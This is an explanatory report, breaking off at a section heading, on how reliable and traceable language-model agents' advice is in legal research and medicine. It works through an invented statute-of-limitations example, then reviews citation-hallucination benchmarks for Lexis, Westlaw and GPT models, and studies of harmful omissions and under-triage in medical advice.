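# Language-model agents as advisers in law, medicine and investment: how reliable and how traceable their recommendations are

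## What an advisory agent does and how its advice can fail

An advisory agent is a language model that searches for information, calls other software and works through several steps to produce a recommendation that a person then acts on. In law, an agent might research whether a client can still sue. In medicine, it might suggest a diagnosis or a treatment, and in investment, it might propose how to divide a portfolio. The lawyer, doctor or investor often sees only the final recommendation, not the steps that led to it.

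### Who uses such tools

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of surveyed attorneys used it, up from 30% two years earlier, and that legal research was the most common use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gives a higher figure from a different group of more than 700 lawyers. Agents are much less common. In *AI in the legal profession*, Black (2026) summarises a Thomson Reuters survey in which 16% of law firms already used "agentic AI" and another 19% planned to. Warren (2026), writing about the same survey for Thomson Reuters in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, puts widespread use at under 20% of organisations. The company sells such tools, so its growth expectations deserve some caution.

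The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the best recent source on doctors in the United States. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

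The Investment Adviser Association's *AI Dominates Compliance Priorities at Historic Margin* (2026) covers 411 investment adviser firms. Of these, 80% had formally adopted AI tools for some purpose, 48% had a formal procedure for human oversight of the output, and 37% had one for testing it. Clients also use AI directly. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by Britain's financial regulator of 666 people aged 18 to 40, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Neither the medical nor the investment figures separate agents from ordinary chatbots, so they don't show how much of this advice comes from agents.

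### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large collection of documents until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can usually give the year a court decided a famous case, because that year appeared next to the case's name many times in the training text. It produces a year for an obscure case in the same way, and that year looks just as plausible whether or not it is right. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, call answering from training alone the "closed-book" setting.

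In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program first searches a collection for documents relevant to the question. Many systems do this by turning the question and every document into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picking the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The program then gives the model the retrieved text along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. This lets the answer draw on the actual words of a statute, for example. But the search may return the wrong documents, and the model may misread the right ones or fall back on what it learned in training.

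Simple RAG searches once and then answers, whereas an agent works in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that builds the model's inputs, calls the tools and keeps track of the work so far. The model writes out a next step, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. What the agent reads in later rounds therefore depends on what it searched for in earlier ones.

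Some systems also divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A run is one complete execution of a system, from the question to the recommendation, however many agents are involved.

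### One run, step by step

The following example is invented, including the state, its statutes and its court rulings. On 1 December 2026, a lawyer asks an agent whether a client's claim against a county hospital is out of time. The client had an operation there on 10 March 2023, and a scan on 15 January 2026 showed a surgical sponge still inside her. Nobody has written to the hospital yet.

In this state a patient must file a claim for medical negligence within two years of discovering the injury, so the client has until 15 January 2028. Under a separate statute that protects public bodies, anyone who wants to sue a county must send it written notice within one year of the discovery or lose the claim. The notice is due by 15 January 2027, a little over six weeks away, and good advice has to include that deadline.

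The agent first plans to find the limitation period for medical negligence, find out when the period starts, and work out the date. Each step is sensible, but the plan omits the word "county". Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call this restriction neglect, meaning that the agent can carry out the plan but the plan silently omits a condition in the user's request. They tested research agents on 100 queries picked to provoke errors. The five agents for which they could measure restriction neglect never addressed between 4% and 28% of the conditions.

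A plan can also introduce a false fact. If it opens with "the three-year period", which the model learned from older texts, the agent may look for confirmation of three years in later steps. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 693 agent runs with the errors marked by hand, includes a similar case in which an agent mislabelled three regions in its first step, fed the wrong labels to Python code and ended with a wrong answer. Its classification also covers errors that come from the user. If a lawyer mistypes the date of the scan, the agent will give a wrong deadline even if it does everything else properly.

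Next the agent searches a legal database for "medical negligence limitation period". Suppose the state shortened the period from three years to two in 2022. A 2016 ruling that discusses the three-year rule at length may match the query better than the short new statute does. Magesh and colleagues point out that similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, because the applicable rule changes with the place and the date. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes the right jurisdiction and date among the things legal retrieval must ensure. The agent might also enter the neighbouring state in the jurisdiction field, or skip a search it needed. In this run it finds the current statute but never searches for claims against counties.

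The database returns thirty documents, which the agent condenses into notes. A practice guide mentions the notice rule in passing on page 19, but the agent omits it from its note on the guide. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Zhan et al., 2026) lists this neglect of evidence already retrieved as a separate type of search-agent error, called "observation neglect". The paper adds that in longer research, sources can contradict each other and the original task can lose prominence as text accumulates.

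Condensing a single document seems easier than summarising several together. Hirsch and colleagues checked samples of output from three open-source research systems. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes, including lost citations, in about 1% to 15% of items, while a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. These components belonged to different systems, though, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

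The agent drafts its reasoning from its notes. The period is two years from discovery, which was on 15 January 2026, so it ends on 15 January 2028. This run calculates the date correctly, but another might count from the operation and conclude that the period ended on 10 March 2025. The client would then give up a valid claim.

Then the agent attaches sources to its sentences. It links the two-year period to the statute, but it needs a court ruling to support the rule that the period starts at discovery. A model can invent the name and number of a ruling, or cite a real one about something else. A less striking failure, which Hirsch and colleagues report, is that a sentence repeats the notes accurately but loses some or all of its citations. In this run, both citations are correct.

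The agent advises that the claim is in time and should be filed by 15 January 2028. It has stopped before covering everything the question required, a failure that the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) treats as a separate category. The lawyer reads the clear half-page answer, opens both links and sees that the statute and the ruling support what the agent wrote. The lawyer then sets a reminder for October 2027, nine months after the claim actually expires.

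### Right answers and supported answers

Every sentence in that recommendation was true, but the advice contained an omission error, meaning that it left out something it should have included. The missing information may be an exception to a legal rule or a test that a patient needs before treatment. Advice contains a commission error when it states or recommends something wrong, such as the March 2025 deadline.

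An agent's citations can be fabricated, meaning that the source does not exist, or misgrounded, meaning that the source exists but does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a misgrounded answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case on the rights of suspects in police custody. The statement is correct, but the case does not support it. They therefore judge separately whether an answer is correct and whether valid sources support it.

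Hallucination covers both false output and output that cites a source that does not support it. Companies have sometimes used the word more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters executive who appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, a tool could be free of hallucinations even if every link led to a real but irrelevant ruling.

The lawyer's question could have produced any of these answers:

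| Advice | Source cited | Is the advice right? | Does the source support it? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the county by 15 January 2027, file by 15 January 2028 | Both statutes | Yes | Yes | None |
| The same | A real ruling on car accidents | Yes | No | Misgrounded citation |
| The same | A ruling that does not exist | Yes | No | Fabricated citation |
| File by 15 January 2028 | The two-year statute and a ruling on discovery | No | Yes | Omission error |
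| The claim expired on 10 March 2025 | The two-year statute | No | No | Commission error and misgrounded citation |

Magesh and colleagues would probably score the advice to file by 15 January 2028 as accurate. They label an answer correct if its content is true and relevant and its citations are valid, even if it does not fully address the question. That is reasonable for a study of false statements, but it means that readers can infer little about missed deadlines from a low hallucination rate.

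### Three questions about one piece of advice

People who ask whether an agent is reliable may be asking whether its advice is right, whether anyone can establish where the advice came from, or whether the person using it notices when the advice is wrong. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Whether the advice is right depends on the law and the facts. An expert can check the deadline an agent gives a lawyer without knowing how the agent arrived at it. The agent can also give the right deadline while citing an unrelated ruling on car accidents.

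A claim's origin is how the agent came to produce it. A link to the statute lets the lawyer see that the statute supports "two years", meaning that it gives good reason to believe the claim, but the link does not show that the agent took the figure from the statute. The model may have produced the figure from its training and looked for a citation afterwards. In that case the statute supports the claim but did not influence it, meaning that it did not help to cause the output. Origin matters most after something has gone wrong. To prevent a repeat of the missing notice rule, someone needs to know whether the search failed to return the rule or the agent dropped it from its notes. The finished recommendation looks the same either way, so only a sufficiently detailed log of the run could show which happened.

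Whether the user notices an error depends partly on its kind. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up. Magesh and colleagues consider a misused real case potentially more dangerous, because to catch it the lawyer has to read and understand the source, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim. An omission is even harder to catch, since there is nothing on the page to check. In the FCA survey, 86% of respondents understood the need to check the sources an AI tool refers to, but 38% also thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information counts against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The lawyer in the example did check the sources, but the word "county" in the lawyer's own question also counted against the advice.

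## Legal research: invented cases and misread authorities

In the county hospital example, the agent correctly cited a real statute and a real ruling. A language model working from memory often fails at this simpler task, because legal citations follow a fixed pattern that is easy to fill with plausible but invented names and numbers.

### Why models invent cases

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains the American pattern for citing cases with the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The parties' names come first. "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, a printed collection of court decisions. The passage that supports the lawyer's point is on page 767, and the brackets give the court and the year.

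A model that has read many such citations learns what usually goes together. It may learn, for instance, that volume numbers just under 1,000 in that series go with 1993. But nothing about a case determines the page on which it starts, so a model that doesn't remember the page has to guess. Sometimes the parts are real but don't belong together. One citation that the researchers describe gives the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the numbers 995 F.2d 348, which belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

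To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained invented citations and reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced them. A typical prompt describes a plaintiff who cannot afford the court fees and asks for a formal objection that cites relevant cases. They gave the prompts to eight OpenAI models, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and numbers belonged to different cases.

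About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The cause of the rise is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and those cases are less famous, which makes them harder to reproduce correctly. But GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and still had the lowest rate, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

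These rates are per citation, and a legal brief contains many citations. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one bad citation about 12% of the time at the lower rate and about 49% of the time at the higher rate.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web while they wrote, which makes the result hard to apply to current tools. If the models could not search, the experiment measured their memory, and 6.57% is a poor guide to how an agent that looks cases up would perform. If they could, the result is more worrying, because GPT-5.1 got cases wrong even though it could have checked them. The experiment did not include any specialised legal research product, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

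### Real cases, wrong law

Retrieval removes many invented cases. A tool that has just fetched a decision can copy its name and numbers from the database, and ordinary software can check that every citation matches a stored document. In 2024 Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told the legal technology news site LawNext that the company's research tool, Lexis+ AI, worked this way. He said that if a citation appeared without a link, the company had been unable to validate it. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (2026), the legal products of two general AI companies, Google and Anthropic, also draw on outside legal databases instead of relying only on the model's memory.

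Such a check shows that a decision exists, but not what the court decided. A judicial opinion usually sets out the facts, both sides' arguments and the reasoning of lower courts, as well as older rules that the judges may reject. Other courts have to follow only the holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question in front of it. A search can return a passage from any part of the opinion, so the model has to work out whose view the passage expresses.

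Magesh and colleagues found many answers that misread the authorities they cited. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. The tool also gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. These cases all exist, so a check for invented citations would not catch any of the errors.

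Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case that Westlaw's records marked as overruled. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the citation that would have led the lawyer to the error.

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

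These examples come from a preregistered study by Magesh and colleagues, who recorded their plan and questions before running the test. This prevented them from choosing questions according to how the tools answered. They wrote or adapted 162 questions and copied 40 word for word from an existing benchmark and from practice material for the bar exam. Of the 202 questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 were on matters where the answer depends on the place or date, 30 were on simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024 they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, which had no database to search.

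Legal experts on the team graded each answer by hand as accurate (correct and properly supported), hallucinated or incomplete. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or made correct claims without citing anything. Another grader, who had seen only the written instructions, agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but its rate was that low mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. When the two Thomson Reuters products, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

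The products also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the tool had found relevant documents, so many of its errors would have remained even with better search. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis's 219, which gave each answer more chances to include something false.

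The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main research tool. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides, templates and articles. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without getting it. In one example, the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case in which she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise, but a law firm's head of knowledge services tried the question in the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer.

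Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) covered the retest, which produced the 33% figure. The company's objection was fair, and the right product answered far more questions accurately than the one tested first, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. LexisNexis also objected, saying that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, and that it had upgraded its product in late April, after most of the testing.

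Both companies have changed their tools since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released that August. Liu and colleagues' survey of legal agents describes CoCounsel Legal as planning its own research and Protégé as using several agents. The range of 17% to 33% was therefore measured on earlier tools.

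AI tools still misread authorities, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a law office had prepared with CoCounsel, although the authorities cited were real. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings, reviewed by a court in October 2026, whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases don't show how often the problem occurs.

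### AI products against lawyers

*VLAIR*, a study of legal research that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, compared AI products with lawyers, a comparison missing from the figures above. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of everyday practice, along with reference answers. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which could search the web, answered the questions in July 2025. So did lawyers from one US firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

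Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%, so an accurate and clear answer with no sources could score 60%. The AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. These averages include partial credit, so 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were right.

ChatGPT and the legal products were both about 80% accurate, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks on the other types partly because their shorter answers could leave out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers came from a single firm, and neither they nor the tools could ask follow-up questions, so the comparison is narrower than the headline of LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General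 AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) suggests.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. There were only 14 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and ChatGPT showed no drop. The test also made research easier by telling participants where to look, for example in federal case law, which an agent normally has to work out for itself.

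Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Lexis+ AI also withdrew from Vals AI's first study, which covered other legal tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Vendors have more reason to withdraw after a bad result than after a good one, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. They also don't cover Lexis or Westlaw.

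### Research agents in 2026

Vals AI's newer and much stricter test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 413 questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026. Each model worked as an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, and read and store documents. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and listed the points a correct answer to each must include, about nine on average. An answer passed only if it included every point and every link led to the source it claimed to.

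The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks but passed on only 42.9% of the questions. Small chances of error add up when an answer must get every point right to pass. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of nine points right would get all nine right only 39% of the time, if the points were independent. About 41% of the failed answers missed a requirement that the attorneys had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion.

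The grader was another language model, GPT-5.4. On a sample of individual points, its grades matched the majority view of three attorneys 87% of the time, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another.

Only 4.3% of runs contained every required point but failed solely because of a bad link. The total rate of bad links may be higher, since an answer can have one and also miss a required point. Still, checking the links alone would leave most failures undetected.

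Access to sources made a large difference. Without tools, Opus 4.8 passed 8.7% of the questions. More searching did not always improve results. Kimi K2.6 used about 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Opus 4.8 used about 29 calls. The agents passed 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting sources, compared with 29.9% of other questions. They did about as well as usual on questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law.

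Scores on two legal benchmarks are rising quickly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the pass rate on Legal Research Bench rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, which gives an agent the documents for a client's matter, the share of matters completed in full rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. No model has yet completed a matter in full on a third test, LegalReasonBench.

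These tests use general models in a purpose-built research setup. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) instead tested Lexis and Westlaw tools that compare the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a US Department of Labor survey. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw's tool 58%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

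The two tools made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the government's survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Asked whether Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws and left out Alabama, which does allow these deductions. A lawyer could discover the Alaska error by reading the cited sections, but nothing in the Lexis answer indicated that Alabama was missing.

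The comparison has two weaknesses. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems. The government's survey was also incomplete. Correcting it raised the accuracy of the researchers' own system, STARA, from 83% to 92%, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so some of Westlaw's apparent errors may have been real laws. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that were in the survey, which the survey's gaps can't explain.

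### Contract review

In contract review, the model is usually given the text it has to analyse, so it has less to find. The same is mostly true of LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks that includes contract analysis. On Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), the best models scored about 88.5% in October. That is far above the pass rates for open-ended research, but LegalBench's tasks are also shorter and scored more leniently.

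Percipient's *New Study* (2026) tested models from six developers on more realistic work, including marking up contracts, sorting documents and writing opinions on insurance coverage. Experienced attorneys graded the results without knowing which model had produced them. In document review, nine of the ten model versions scored within eight points of one another, but on insurance coverage the gap between models reached 37 points. Versions that spent longer reasoning did better on contract review. Similar scores don't mean the models are reliable, since they could all miss the same clause. Percipient sells help with assessing legal AI, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters.

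### One answer, four scores

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, points out that these studies do not measure the same tasks. They also count different things. The hospital agent's advice to file by 15 January 2028, which cited its sources correctly but missed the deadline for notifying the county, would probably score as follows:

| Study | What it scores | Likely result for the hospital advice |
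|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether each cited case exists under that name | No error |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whether the answer is true and its sources support it | Accurate |
| Vals AI, 2025 | Accuracy, sources and presentation, with partial credit | Good marks for sources, lost marks for accuracy |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Whether the answer contains every required point and its links are valid | Fail |

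A product could therefore have very few invented citations but a moderate hallucination rate and a low rate of complete answers. People sometimes confuse these measures. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the 17% to 33% result as a rate of fabricated citations, but Magesh and colleagues also counted false statements and misuse of real cases, and they found fabrication only occasionally.

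The choice of database also affects how many citations appear to be invented. Liu and colleagues looked up nearly 28,000 citations from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed. About 10% were missing from CourtListener, so checking that database alone would have misclassified many real cases as inventions. In their own experiment, the researchers also checked Westlaw to avoid this error.

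The choice of questions also affects the results. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult ones to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and they warn that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Drozdov and colleagues left out questions of strategy and judgement because these have no single correct answer.

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that attorneys should judge whether finished work is complete, accurate and usable, which it considers a different standard from a good score on a public benchmark. This standard would cover more of what lawyers do. But to notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what the answer should have contained, and attorneys took about four hours per question to establish that for Legal Research Bench.

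## Medical advice: harmful recommendations and omissions

Medical advice can harm a patient even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a urinary infection. An agent recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for such infections, and gives the correct dose. It doesn't mention that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who looks up the dose will find it correct, just as the lawyer in the county hospital example found both citations correct.

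The agent might also leave out a test. It might recommend iron tablets to a 60-year-old man who is short of iron, which is reasonable, but fail to suggest the further tests needed to reveal whether he is losing blood from a bowel tumour. Or it may recognise an illness but misjudge its urgency, and tell someone who needs an emergency department to see a doctor tomorrow. Checking the advice for invented facts would not catch these errors.

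### Severe harm in specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures such errors using 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In these consultations, a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The cases cover ten specialties. Physicians changed details to protect patients' identities, and specialists added missing information where needed, but the cases keep much of the distraction and uncertainty of real requests. The current version includes models tested in May and June 2026.

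In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could have her next dose, due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present this as the weaker answer. Its main fault is that it recommends a dangerous course of action, not that it invents a drug or study.

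To decide what counts as an error, the researchers had eight language models propose appropriate and inappropriate actions for every case. Physicians condensed the 17,278 proposals into 4,249 distinct actions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that good advice should include the action, so leaving it out is an omission error. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is a commission error. Ratings nearer the ends of the scale mean more serious harm, so omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

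Another language model compared each answer with the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that use RAG, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Some of the language models were older, so 24.6% is not a fair estimate for the best models of 2026.

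The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, even the worst model was better than no advice, but its advice could have caused severe harm two-thirds as often as doing nothing.

These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not rates of injury. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. But the grader could only find errors that appeared on the list of actions, so it would miss a harmful suggestion that nobody had anticipated. Most of the cases were puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits.

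Irrelevant details made every model's advice worse, though they affected the clinical tools less than the general models. The researchers also tested the models on ten variants of each case. A language model proposed 20 changes to the case, such as additions to the patient's medical history, and specialists picked ten that should not affect the recommendation. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models' advice but made the clinical tools' advice worse, perhaps because the clinical tools already had detailed instructions from their developers.

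How much a model omits can also depend on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios in the "Golden Hour" group (the golden hour is the period when emergency treatment matters most). It scored 4 on one harm-reduction scenario, where Claude Opus scored 1. Many of these scores rest on a single answer, so they illustrate the variation but don't measure it precisely.

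### The same cases with doctors

Wu and colleagues also gave the Stanford cases to 101 generalist physicians in a randomised study. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers graded these plans and the models' answers with the same score, which rewards complete advice, penalises harmful advice and gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one.

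Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it. They still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The physicians also contributed good ideas. If they had added all of the model's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model.

This comparison probably exaggerates the models' advantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist may see no need to write down every piece of counselling or follow-up, even when instructed to. A model that lists everything gains marks for actions a physician may take without recording. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that doctors without AI would have avoided most of these omissions.

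### Getting the urgency wrong

Triage is deciding how soon a patient needs care, and where. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026, and a test of its triage advice soon received wide attention.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had already set the correct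 choice for each case.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergency patients, recommending less urgent care than they needed, in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It over-triaged patients who could safely have stayed at home in 65% of responses. But the emergency figure comes from only four cases, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The cases were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each presented with and without measurements such as blood tests. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses.

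The asthma answers show that a model can interpret a finding correctly and still give dangerous advice. ChatGPT Health identified the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing. But it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The service also left out crisis support unpredictably. One case described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make such thoughts less dangerous.

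Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test did not resemble an ordinary conversation. The prompt demanded a single letter and prohibited clarifying questions. They gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six other models and varied the format. The under-triage rates on the four emergency cases were:

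| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Case rewritten as a patient's message, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Case rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 50% |

All of the free-text answers behind the 50% figure recommended same-day care. The original scale has no same-day level, so the graders placed these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 multiple-choice attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergency cases in their basic version.

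The objection seriously weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of how often the service fails, but it does not show that the advice was safe. A patient who needs an emergency department now may wait several hours if told to see a doctor today.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the free-text answers on the emergency cases told the patient to seek more urgent care only if some further condition applied, which the patient would have to check or report. In a real conversation, the chatbot could ask about that condition. But *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which revealed each patient's symptoms in stages and tested 11 models at 269 points, found that models often recommend care before asking for the information they need. Even when the models were instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, only 33.5% of responses asked for more information when that was the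 right next step.

Newer models still under-triage some patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. The under-triage rate was 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. On high-risk questions, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, each based on only 50 responses.

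A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting harmful advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency, and in almost all their other answers.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The studies it covers defined under-triage differently, which probably explains part of the range. None of them reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools.

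### HealthBench and its successor

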